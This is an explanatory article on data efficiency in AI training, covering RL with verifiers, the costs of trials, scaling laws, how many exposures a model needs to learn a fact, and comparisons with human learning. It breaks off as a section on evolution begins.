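# Data efficiency and the limits on AI learning where trials are costly or hard to check

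## How do AI models learn today, and what makes a trial cheap and verifiable?

Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Two chess programs can play equally well even if one needed a thousand practice games and the other a hundred million. This matters in AI because the language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents learn from trillions of words of text, and then from millions of practice attempts that a program scores automatically. A drug laboratory can't make that many attempts, and neither can a company choosing which market to enter.

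### Pretraining

A language model is a neural network, nearly always a transformer, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model reads a passage and predicts the next token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The average error of the predictions is called the loss, and pretraining reduces it over a huge corpus. Because the corpus already contains the right answers, nobody has to grade the predictions.

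*K2-Horizon* (2026) is a technical report on six models that a university institute in Abu Dhabi released with their training data. The largest model learned from 15.1 trillion tokens, and four of the smaller ones learned from about 22 trillion each. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports 32 and 33 trillion for the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). These totals measure how much data developers used, which may well be more than a model needs for any particular skill. The K2 team, after all, gave most of its smaller models more text than its largest. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of the K2 corpus were synthetic, meaning that models or programs produced them.

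### Practice against a verifier

Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge but leaves it unreliable on hard problems. Developers make it more reliable with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model trains on its own scored attempts. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer or outcome. The verifier is whatever determines whether the attempt succeeded, and may be a stored answer, a set of software tests, a laboratory measurement or a human judge.

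Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, described one such run in detail. They took a pretrained model and skipped the usual intermediate step of showing it worked solutions. For each question the model wrote 16 rollouts, each up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to twice that later. On a mathematics question the verifier compared the final answer with the known one, and on a programming question it ran the code against test cases. It did not judge the reasoning, beyond checking that the model had put it in the designated place. The training program then gave each rollout an "advantage", a number that sets its score against the rest of its group:

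advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts succeed and score 1, while 12 fail and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of roughly +1.7 and each failure roughly −0.6. The program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the successful rollouts more probable and those in the failures less probable, then gives the updated model new questions. Guo and colleagues ran this for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million rollouts. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, the model's average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

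If all the rollouts in a group succeed, or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. The K2 team discards such groups. A task is therefore useful only while its pass rate, the share of rollouts that succeed, is above zero and below 100%. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and task-building start-ups for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They heard that developers look for a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

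So the model has to stumble on a success before it can learn from one. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, therefore describes RLVR as a way to produce data. Developers use computing power to generate rollouts and check them with a verifier until good ones turn up, then train the model to imitate those. According to the essay, developers also need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in each field for good rollouts to turn up at all.

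Developers now use the method well outside mathematics. The K2 team trained one version of its largest model to do office work in an isolated computer environment. The model produced documents, and a second language model graded them against a list of criteria, so the reward was "verifiable" only in a somewhat loose sense.

### Three things people mean by data efficiency

Data efficiency can refer to three quantities. The first is the data needed to train a model from scratch. People are comparing this quantity when they set a model's trillions of tokens beside the words a child hears. The second is the extra data a pretrained model needs to learn one new skill, such as handling a company's insurance claims. The third is the number of examples a model needs in its prompt, as when a user pastes in three example reports and asks for a fourth. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't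 change the model's parameters.

Pretraining uses many orders of magnitude more data than the training that follows it. The K2 flagship was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then learned office work from 5,600 tasks, reasoning from 7,500 and instruction following from 15,000 prompts. Each update in the office-work training still used 2,048 rollouts, 32 on each of 64 tasks. Such tasks can also take a lot of human effort to create. *The data black hole* estimates that each skill requires hundreds of experts or more, writing sample answers and marking schemes. It bases this on job advertisements and the revenue of the companies that supply the data, so the figure is best read as an impression.

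In-context learning is already much more data-efficient and more flexible than training from scratch, though it has some large weaknesses, according to *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In-context learning can also lower performance, as Guo and colleagues consistently found when they put worked examples in DeepSeek-R1's prompt.

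A model is already pretrained when it starts on an unsolved problem, so what matters is how much data on that problem it still needs, whether in further training or in the prompt. The high cost of pretraining indicates little about that amount.

### What a trial costs

A trial is one attempt and a judgement of how it went. Trials are harder to use for learning when they are expensive or slow, when their outcomes are noisy, or when it is unclear what counts as success.

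Developers pay both to build a task and to run it. Barber and Denain's interviewees said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 to build. To estimate the running cost, Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens. That is $7.50 per rollout and $480 for one pass over the task, or $2,400 if developers use the task five times. Mechanize sells such tasks and has an interest in making expensive ones seem worth the price, but readers can easily redo the arithmetic with other prices.

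Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for DeepSeek-R1 because the evaluations took too long, and this held the model back in that area. Other developers have since worked around the delay. In the K2 team's agent training, the model keeps generating new attempts while the training program updates it on the finished ones, so a slow attempt doesn't delay the others. This works as long as thousands of attempts can run in parallel.

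Noise means that the same quality of work can receive different scores. It can come from the world, as when identical cell cultures grow at different rates, or from the verifier. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes false negatives, where the verifier rejects a correct answer, from false positives, where it accepts a wrong one, and models both as random errors. Technical failures also add noise. The K2 team found that counting a crashed computer environment as a failed attempt could make a solvable task look unsolved, so it now drops any group in which a crash occurs.

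Running more trials averages out noise, but it doesn't resolve doubt about what counts as success. A test suite that misses a bug will miss it every time, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, notes that the group-comparison method amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers. Even a sound test may cover only part of what people want. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs pass the unit tests (small automatic checks on pieces of code), but some are better engineered than others. Writing has no dependable score, so Guo and colleagues relied on human-written data and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

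The table places five kinds of task on these four lines. Its entries are rough orderings, and individual tasks vary a good deal.

| Kind of task | Money | Waiting time | Noise | Doubt about success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task with tests | Low: computing time, once the task exists | Seconds to hours | Low | Some: passing code may still be poor code |
| Formal proof | Low: computing time | Usually seconds to minutes | Almost none | Almost none, if the formal statement says what the mathematician meant |
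| Wet-lab assay (a measurement on real chemicals or cells) | Moderate to high: materials, equipment, staff | Hours to weeks | Moderate to high | Moderate: a result in a dish may not hold in a patient |
| Robot task | Moderate: machines, wear, supervision | Real time, plus resetting the scene | Moderate | Low for placing a cup on a shelf, higher for "tidy the kitchen" |
| Business strategy | Very high | Months to years | Very high: rivals, prices, luck | High: people disagree about the goal and about what caused the result |

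Mathematicians and programmers who use AI already work on the kinds of task in the top two rows. *LLM verification* (2025) describes how they check a model's proofs with a formal tool such as Lean and its code with unit tests. The robot and the assay show that the four costs need not rise together. Anyone can see whether the robot put the cup on the shelf, but each attempt occupies a real machine until it finishes. For a business strategy, all four costs are high, and a firm cannot rerun the same year to find out whether it was lucky.

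Simulation can stand in for trials that are too expensive or risky to run in the real world. IEEE Spectrum gives the example of hurricane relief, where nobody would send an untested AI agent into a live emergency, but the agent can fail a thousand times in a simulated region of ports and roads. However, success in the simulator may not carry over to a real emergency. A cheap assay used in place of a clinical trial has the same advantage and the same weakness. The score from such a substitute is called a proxy reward.

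*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a 2025 essay on the AI researcher Jason Wei's website, generalizes much of this into a rule that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked by degree, not just passed or failed. The first four correspond roughly to the costs above, though money is only implicit. The essay's example of something hard to verify is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which takes years to test.

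The rule is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. According to the essay, AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have set, nearly all of which are easy to verify, and benchmarks without the first four properties would have difficulty becoming popular. If so, AI has been tested on few tasks that are hard to verify.

### Shortages of quantity, quality and coverage

Where trials are costly, data is usually scarce. Forethought, crediting Herbie Bradley, divides data shortages into shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. A shortage of quantity means a developer needs more of the kind of data it already has, such as further coding tasks at the same difficulty. A shortage of quality means the data covers the right skill but at too low a standard, which step-by-step solutions from experts or harder tasks might fix. A shortage of coverage means the skill or knowledge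 is missing from the data altogether. One of Forethought's examples is financial modelling in Excel, where a developer may have thousands of finished spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built one.

Better data efficiency helps most directly with the quantity of data, since a learner that needs fewer examples takes longer to run out of them. It helps with coverage only up to a point, because a model that could learn a factory process from one good recording would still need that recording, and for many kinds of work no recording exists.

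### The claim about discovery

Open-ended discovery means finding new knowledge when nobody has set the goal or the test of success in advance. The claim is that data efficiency limits AI here more than capability does, where capability means the skill a model reaches once it has all the data and practice it needs. If the claim is right, a model no more skilled than today's that learned from a tenth as many trials would discover more than one that learns as slowly as today's but is stronger on tasks with plentiful data and practice. If the claim is wrong, faster learning would make little difference because something else is missing, perhaps a way to tell success from failure or any record of the relevant work.

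*The data black hole* doubts that training has become much more data-efficient in recent years and credits most of the progress to more and better data. It considers this inefficiency tolerable for common office tasks, because a developer trains the model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. A discovery can't spread the cost this way, because each problem needs solving only once. But a data-inefficient system can still make discoveries if attempts are cheap enough. *Asymmetry of verification* cites Google's AlphaEvolve, a guess-and-check system that has produced new mathematical results by optimising candidate solutions against an automatic score. AlphaEvolve had a fixed goal and a cheap test, which open-ended discovery by definition lacks at the start.

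## Why do transformers need so much training data?

Training a language model on more text reliably lowers its loss, but each further improvement takes far more text than the last. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that give the loss as a function of model size, amount of data or computation. They can use these formulas to estimate how much more of each an improvement would require. Why an improvement takes so much more text depends on what the extra text contains and how a transformer learns from it.

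### The Chinchilla law

The best-known scaling law dates from 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model the team then built. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, each of which the model reads once. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can be certain which word follows "She opened the". A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, which would vanish in an infinitely large model. B/D^β, the data term, is the loss due to limited training, because the model has seen only a sample of the language and has taken a limited number of steps towards fitting it.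 The constants A and B set the size of the two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

Halving the data term takes 2^(1/β) times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues reported β as 0.28, which makes the factor about 12. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) read 240 of the original results off the colours in a published plot, fitted the formula again and got 0.37, which makes the factor about 7. The original team confirmed that the discrepancy arose because their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula gives an optimum of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio the team used for Chinchilla, whereas the published formula implied about 70.

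Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values, the corrected formula gives a loss of about 1.97, made up of 1.82 for the floor, 0.08 for model size and 0.075 for data. Halving the data term would require training on 9.3 trillion tokens and would lower the loss by about 0.04. Halving it again would require 62 trillion tokens, roughly four times as many as the largest K2 model was trained on, and would lower the loss by a further 0.02.

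Changes in loss this small can still matter. Chinchilla was trained with the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. By the corrected formula, their losses differ by only about 0.02. Yet Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the questions on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and Gopher 60.0%.

Other teams have since fitted the law to other text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) reports an exponent of 0.35. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) reports 0.435, with a 95% interval of 0.40 to 0.47, from models of up to 600 million parameters. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) fits a separate curve for each model size, using transformers with only two layers, and reports exponents of about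 0.5.

| Fit | Training text | β | Data needed to halve the data term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | MassiveText | 0.28 | 12 times |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | C4 | 0.35 | 7 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | MassiveText | 0.37 | 7 times |
| Qin and colleagues | Dolma-3 | 0.435 | 5 times |
| Barkeshli and colleagues | FineWeb-Edu | about 0.5 | 4 times |

The teams in the table used different text, model sizes and fitting methods, so the table doesn't show that models got better at learning. The fitting method alone can make a large difference. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving the floor E out of a fit can make an exponent look less than half as large as it is.

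The formula is also more reliable for dividing a computing budget between model size and data than for predicting losses. Developers use it to justify increasing the two roughly in step, and that advice held up when *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis. But when *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to the smaller of the original runs, the formula predicted the losses of much larger runs poorly, and the errors grew with the gap in computation. The figure of 62 trillion tokens is therefore a rough estimate.

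### Why the curve is a slow power law

A quantity that shrinks as 1/D^β, where D is the amount of training data, follows a power law, so each halving requires multiplying the data by a fixed factor. One common explanation is that knowledge has a long tail, with a few skills and facts that come up constantly in text and a vast number that come up rarely.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives a scaling law from this idea. It assumes that a model learns separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and that the k-th most common quantum is useful on a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1). A model learns a quantum once the training data contains some minimum number of examples of it, so with D tokens it learns the quanta down to a rank n that grows as D^(1/(α+1)). The rarer quanta it has not learned add a loss proportional to 1/n^α,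 so the loss above the floor falls as 1/D^(α/(α+1)).

If α is 0.4, the model has to learn 5.7 times as many quanta to halve the remaining loss. The new quanta are rarer than the ones it has already learned, so it needs 11 times as much data for the rarest to appear often enough. Most of the additional text helps little because it repeats what the model has already learned.

Michaud and colleagues used this value of α in an artificial test with 500 small puzzles, some common and some rare. For each puzzle, a network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 added up to an odd or even number. The networks learned each puzzle fairly abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly along the predicted curve.

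The evidence from real language is weaker. The team took 10,000 tokens that a small language model predicted well and grouped those that seemed to draw on the same skill. Group size fell with rank at a slope of −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The team puts the uncertainty in that slope at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but is only a weak test of it.

The theory can also be checked against fitted scaling laws, because it implies that the exponent for data is always smaller than the exponent for model size. The original Chinchilla fit has a data exponent of 0.28, close to the predicted 0.25. The corrected fit has 0.37 against a predicted 0.26, and Qin and colleagues found 0.435 against a predicted 0.22. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) suggests a possible fix. For a single pass over the data, the derivation assumes that the time to learn a skill is inversely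 proportional to its frequency, which holds only for the simplest way of updating parameters. If the model instead learns skills one after another, each in about the same time, the two exponents are equal. This is close to the corrected Chinchilla fit, but the data exponent from Qin and colleagues is still well above this prediction.

Critics also doubt that skills are separate units. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory treats skills as independent when many build on one another. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. In their own data, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, not all at once. However, a long tail can produce scaling laws without discrete skills. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the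 same exponents as a special case of a broader model in which networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives a scaling law from long-tailed word frequencies alone. That law closely matches experiments on two collections of English text, though it concerns the width of the model and not the amount of data.

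Sharma and Kaplan (2020) propose a different, geometric theory in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. A trained network represents each passage as a point in a space of very many dimensions, but the points lie on a surface with fewer dimensions, d, which is roughly the number of independent ways passages can differ that matter for predicting the next token. In this theory, the network divides the surface into small regions and fits a simple function in each. Halving the width of the regions in every direction takes 2^d times as many regions. The loss falls with the fourth power of the width, so it falls as 1/N^(4/d), where N is the number of parameters. Halving the loss therefore takes 8 times as many parameters if d is 12, and about 1,000 times as many if d is 40.

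Sharma and Kaplan state their law for model size, assuming plentiful data. With Yasaman Bahri and other colleagues, they later extended the argument to data, where the training examples have to cover the surface. The prediction worked well on artificial tasks with a known number of dimensions. For language models, the measured exponent implied about 53 dimensions, but direct measurement gave at least 90. This doesn't contradict the theory, because 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent, but a limit so far below the measured value doesn't explain it.

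The most precise predictions so far come from the statistics of text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that words near each other are statistically related and that the relation weakens with distance. In a small corpus, the weak long-distance relations are indistinguishable from chance. Chance fluctuations shrink with the square root of the amount of text, so four times the text reveals relations half as strong. More data therefore lets a model use context from further back. The benefit depends on how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context lengthens.

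Both rates can be measured. In TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by AI models, the strength of the relation falls as distance to the power 0.88, and the uncertainty about the next token falls as context length to the power 0.325. The exponent for data should then be 0.325 ÷ (2 × 0.88), or about 0.185, which means that ten times the text makes the usable context about 3.7 times as long and cuts the loss by about a third. The same calculation gives an exponent of 0.141 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. The team trained transformers from scratch on each collection, and their learning curves closely followed the predicted slopes, although the prediction uses no constants fitted to those curves.

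These exponents are much lower than those in the table, apparently partly because Cagnetta and colleagues fit the loss without subtracting a floor. Their experiments reached a usable context of only a few tens of tokens, and they point out that it is an open question whether the theory holds for trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens.

Barkeshli and colleagues complicate all of these accounts. They trained small transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points, joined at random by about 50,000 links. Nothing in this data has a long tail, yet the loss still followed a power law, with an exponent of about 0.75 for data. This is fast, since each halving of the loss needs only 2.5 times the data. With English text the exponent was about 0.5, and it stayed near 0.5 even when the team simplified the text until each word depended only on the one before.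 This is hard to explain by the theory of lengthening context, because such text has no long-distance relations for a model to discover. The result fits better with the idea that rare material makes learning slow, because the simplified text's word frequencies still have a long tail.

How much a better method can reduce the data needed depends on whether it can change the exponent or only the constant B. At an exponent of 0.37, halving B would cut the data needed by a factor of about 7 at every scale. Raising the exponent helps more the further training goes. Shrinking the data term to an eighth of its size takes about 290 times the data at an exponent of 0.37 but only 64 times at 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to try to raise the exponents. Sharma and Kaplan suspect that the exponent depends mostly on the data, and that a broad range of designs would share it and differ only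 in the constant. Cagnetta and colleagues suspect the same, but leave open that some undiscovered design or learning method could do better.

### What one fact costs

The long-tail theory assumes that a model needs some minimum number of examples but doesn't specify how many. Researchers can measure this number by training models on invented facts, because they then know how often each fact appears in the training data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people and trained models on them from scratch. They counted each appearance of a fact, in any wording, as one exposure. The models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures per fact, and about 1 bit after 100.

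In this data a birth date is one of 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits. Storing it takes the capacity of 8 parameters after 1,000 exposures and 16 parameters after 100. Filling a model efficiently takes 1,000 exposures to each fact, but a model with spare capacity can learn a fact from fewer.

Real training data also mixes useful facts with other text. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of junk for every useful one, a model's capacity to store useful facts it saw 100 times fell 20-fold. For facts it saw 1,000 times, capacity fell by only about a quarter, so poor data most reduces the storage of rare facts. Putting a special marker in front of the useful passages, much as a web address might identify a reliable site, reduced the 20-fold loss to a 2-fold one.

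*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar range from a different experiment, which inserted invented facts into the pretraining data of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

Figures like these help explain why developers use trillions of tokens. The largest K2 model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, so a fact that appears once in every 50 billion tokens would appear about 300 times in its training data. But a result that a laboratory published last month may appear in only one document.

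Studies of real facts show the same dependence on frequency. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when they had seen more of these documents, and the paper found evidence that the relationship was causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to reach competitive accuracy on questions with little support in the pretraining data. Letting models look up documents made their accuracy less dependent on how often a fact appeared in that data.

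Later work has supported the main finding from 2022 but added exceptions. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that frequency strongly predicts recall across many languages. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a one-billion-parameter model through pretraining and found that it learned some facts with ten mentions or fewer and forgot some with more than a thousand. Counts from real text may also overstate how many times a model must see a fact to learn it, because a document can mention a person and a city without stating that she was born there.

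A model may also store a fact without being able to use it well. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared training on one statement, repeated many times, with training on varied restatements. Models trained on the repeated statement often gave roughly right answers, but they scored 26 to 28 percentage points lower under stricter grading. The failures came on questions that required applying the fact or combining it with another. Varied wording made the knowledge more flexible, even when the training included no examples of such questions, but a model that has only one document on a subject has only one wording to learn from.

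In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave pretrained models the same information either in the prompt or through further training. Overall, the models generalized more flexibly from the prompt, though further training did as well in some cases, such as when a reversed relation was part of a larger body of knowledge.

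One plausible reason is that training on a document makes its sentences more probable in the order they were written. If the document says that a certain chemist discovered a certain enzyme, training makes the model better at recalling the enzyme from the chemist, but may do little for a question that starts from the enzyme. When the document is in the prompt, the model can use reading skills it already has to look at any part of it while answering. Lampinen and colleagues improved the results of training by having the model draw inferences from the material in its prompt and adding them to the training data.

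A related experiment suggests that models can't fully use the text they were trained on. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 3 billion parameters and then let them look up passages while answering questions. Looking up passages from text a model had already trained on gave 72 to 92% of the improvement that came from looking up passages from new text. If training had made the old text fully usable, looking it up again should have helped much less.

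### Is the transformer to blame?

A transformer starts with weak built-in assumptions. It uses a mechanism called attention to work out which other tokens are relevant to each token, and it has to learn from data how to judge relevance. A convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, assumes from the start that neighbouring inputs belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs. If those assumptions suit the data, the network doesn't need examples to learn them. This is why convolutional networks learn some artificial languages better than transformers do from limited data, as Cagnetta and colleagues note, though they caution that this may not carry over to natural language.

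Attention can also reduce the amount of training data a model needs. In *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which each output depends on a few tokens in a long sequence, and the prompt indicates where those tokens are. They proved that if a one-layer transformer has enough attention heads, which look up tokens, the number of examples it needs barely grows with the length of the sequence. For a recurrent network, which reads tokens in order and keeps a running summary, the number grows as a power of the length, even with unlimited computation. On a simpler version of the task, the recurrent network catches up, but a feedforward network, which has neither attention nor a running summary, still needs examples in proportion to the length. The task suits attention unusually well, so transformers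 may not have this advantage elsewhere, but the proof shows that they don't always need more data than the alternatives.

Direct comparisons on real text show modest differences between transformers and other designs. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained four designs on the same 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested their recall of facts. Two were transformers, modelled on GPT-2 and LLaMA, and the others were xLSTM, a modern recurrent network, and Mamba2, which also carries a running summary of the text. The larger versions had around 400 million parameters. On facts that appeared fewer than 1,024 times, their accuracy was 32.7% for the LLaMA design, 30.5% for Mamba2, 29.0% for xLSTM and 28.6% for the GPT-2 design, so the best and the worst were both transformers. On facts that appeared more often, every design scored between 81 and 88%.

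How transformer architectures compare depends on the number of exposures to each fact in training. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a modernized GPT-2 stored 1.3 times as much knowledge as LLaMA after 100 exposures per fact, but that the difference disappeared after 1,000. Such differences between architectures are much smaller than the gap between needing hundreds of exposures to learn a fact and needing only one.

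*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* compares transformers with newborn chicks. Researchers raised the chicks in chambers containing a single object, then rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine and recorded what a chick moving through them would see. They trained vision transformers on those images without labels, using the order of the images in time as the training signal. The transformers learned to recognize the object from new angles, as the chicks did. The experiment tested only one basic visual skill, so it leaves open how transformers compare with children learning a language. But it counts against the view that attention-based networks are inherently inefficient with data, since images like those a chick would see were enough for them to learn this skill.

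In-context learning also shows that the transformer design allows fast learning. A transformer that needs hundreds of exposures to store a fact in its parameters can use that fact after reading it once in its prompt. Learning is slow when information has to be stored in the parameters through many small adjustments. However, the model can use a prompt this well only after pretraining on trillions of tokens.

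## How large is the gap between models and people, and what explains it?

People learn languages, driving and difficult games from far less data than AI systems use. The size of the gap and the explanations for it both depend on what one counts. By some counts AI systems use millions of times more data, while by others a child takes in more data than any language model.

### Words, miles and games

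Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years, at 16 waking hours a day, that is about 105,000 hours and roughly 200 million words, or 270 million tokens. The largest K2 model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens and one of DeepSeek's on 33 trillion, which is 57,000 and 124,000 times as many. Patel puts the ratio at close to a million, which would require a training corpus of about 200 trillion tokens.

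A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong argues that most of the gap disappears on closer inspection. It gives similar figures for language and adds two other comparisons. The table combines its figures with Patel's. The mileage is based on an assumed average speed of 30 miles an hour for a learner.

| Skill | Person | AI system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 270 million tokens by age 18 | 15 to 33 trillion tokens | 57,000 to 124,000 |
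| Driving | 20 hours of practice, or 600 miles | Waymo's driverless cars: 200 million miles. Tesla's customers, supervising its software: 10 billion miles | 330,000 and 17 million |
| StarCraft II, a strategy game | Under a year of play | AlphaStar: 18 years of recorded human games, then 13,300 years of play against itself | More than 13,000 |

These ratios are hard to interpret because data efficiency compares how much data learners need to reach the same level of skill, and the learners in the table reach different levels. A language model trained on 15 trillion tokens has learned more law, chemistry and programming than any one person. The mileages show how far the fleets have driven, which may be much more than the software needed to learn.

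### Earlier experience

A teenager starting driving lessons has spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. A system that starts from random parameters has to get all of this from its training data. The LessWrong essay therefore treats the driving lessons as the last, short stage of a long training run.

Its best evidence is a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues built a simple platform game, where the player climbs ladders and avoids monsters, and then removed the cues that people normally rely on. In one version, plain blocks replaced the recognizable objects. In others, textures hid which ladders and surfaces the player could use, things with the same function looked different, or the whole game lay on its side. Most of these changes slowed people down substantially. When the researchers hid the main visual cues about objects together, people's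 finishing time rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Their exploration became close to random, and many said they had resorted to memorizing moves.

Dubey and colleagues also tested a learning program built to seek novelty, using a smaller game of the same kind. Hiding what the objects were, or which surfaces were usable, made little difference because the program had no prior knowledge of such things, such as that ladders are for climbing. But it slowed down when things with the same function no longer looked alike.

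Familiar cues therefore accounted for a factor of more than ten in this game. Experience probably contributes more than that, because even in the hardest version people still knew that objects persist, that actions have causes, and how to steer a figure around a screen. However, even a factor of a hundred is a small part of the ratios in the table, and the players still finished a nearly unrecognizable game in less than half an hour.

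For driving, the comparison can include the learner's life before the first lesson. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's 200 million miles took about 6.7 million hours and Tesla's 10 billion took about 330 million, so the ratios of machine to human experience fall to roughly 70 for Waymo and 3,600 for Tesla. Patel puts the remaining difference at three to four orders of magnitude. That fits Tesla's mileage, but it fits Waymo's only if one also counts the billions of miles its software has driven in simulation.

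The cars are also limited by the size of their networks, which has little to do with how they learn. The steering network must fit on the car's own computer, which in current Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory. According to the LessWrong essay, that leaves room for about 32 billion parameters at most, compared with some 150 trillion synapses (connections between neurons) in a human brain. A smaller network needs more data to reach the same error, and one that is too small may never reach it.

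Earlier experience can't explain the language gap in the same way, because the 200 million words already cover a person's whole childhood. If experience explains that gap, it must be experience of something other than words.

### What the senses take in

Children hear words while looking at, touching and moving through the things the words describe. The LessWrong essay corrects a well-known estimate of how much data this involves, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun presented in 2024. An optic nerve has about a million fibres, and measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest that each carries about 10 bits a second, where LeCun had assumed 80. The second eye sees nearly the same scene and adds perhaps 20%. The calculation then runs:

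1,000,000 fibres × 10 bits × 1.2 = 12 million bits a second

12 million bits × 200 million waking seconds by age 12 = 2,400 trillion bits

A text corpus of 40 trillion tokens, one of the largest published, holds 160 trillion bits at about 4 bits of information per token. By age 12, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information. Under LeCun's assumptions, the ratio would be about 170. Measuring the text by its size on disk, at 16 bits per token, lowers the ratio from about 15 to about 4.

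Taken at face value, this reverses the gap, but raw signal from the eye is a generous measure of data. Most of what a child sees in one second closely resembles what she saw the second before, and the estimate doesn't adjust for such repetition over longer periods. Patel counts the same stream in tokens and gets tens to hundreds of billions of them by adulthood. The optic-nerve estimate corresponds to about 600 trillion tokens, around a thousand times the top of Patel's range. The comparison also leaves out the images and video that many models now train on.

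People born blind offer a more direct test. Steven Byrnes, who researches how brain-like AI might work, points out in a reply to the essay that blind and deafblind people are as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that need the missing sense. He says, from memory, that vision makes up more than 99% of sensory data. If so, a child born blind takes in at most about 24 trillion bits by age 12, a seventh of the text corpus. Patel makes a similar point about deaf people who rely on signing and reading and take in far fewer than 200 million words.

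Byrnes admits that the share is controversial, and it matters a lot here. The LessWrong essay's guess is that hearing, touch and the sense of one's own movement together add about as much information as vision. If so, a blind child would still receive many times more information than the corpus holds. Evidence from blind people therefore rules out the volume of visual data as the reason people learn quickly, but it leaves open whether handling and moving among real things makes words easier to learn.

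### Evolution and the size of the brain

Another explanation for the difference in word counts is that evolution served as pretraining. Over hundreds of millions of years, animals that learned the wrong things died, and newborns inherit the results of that selection.

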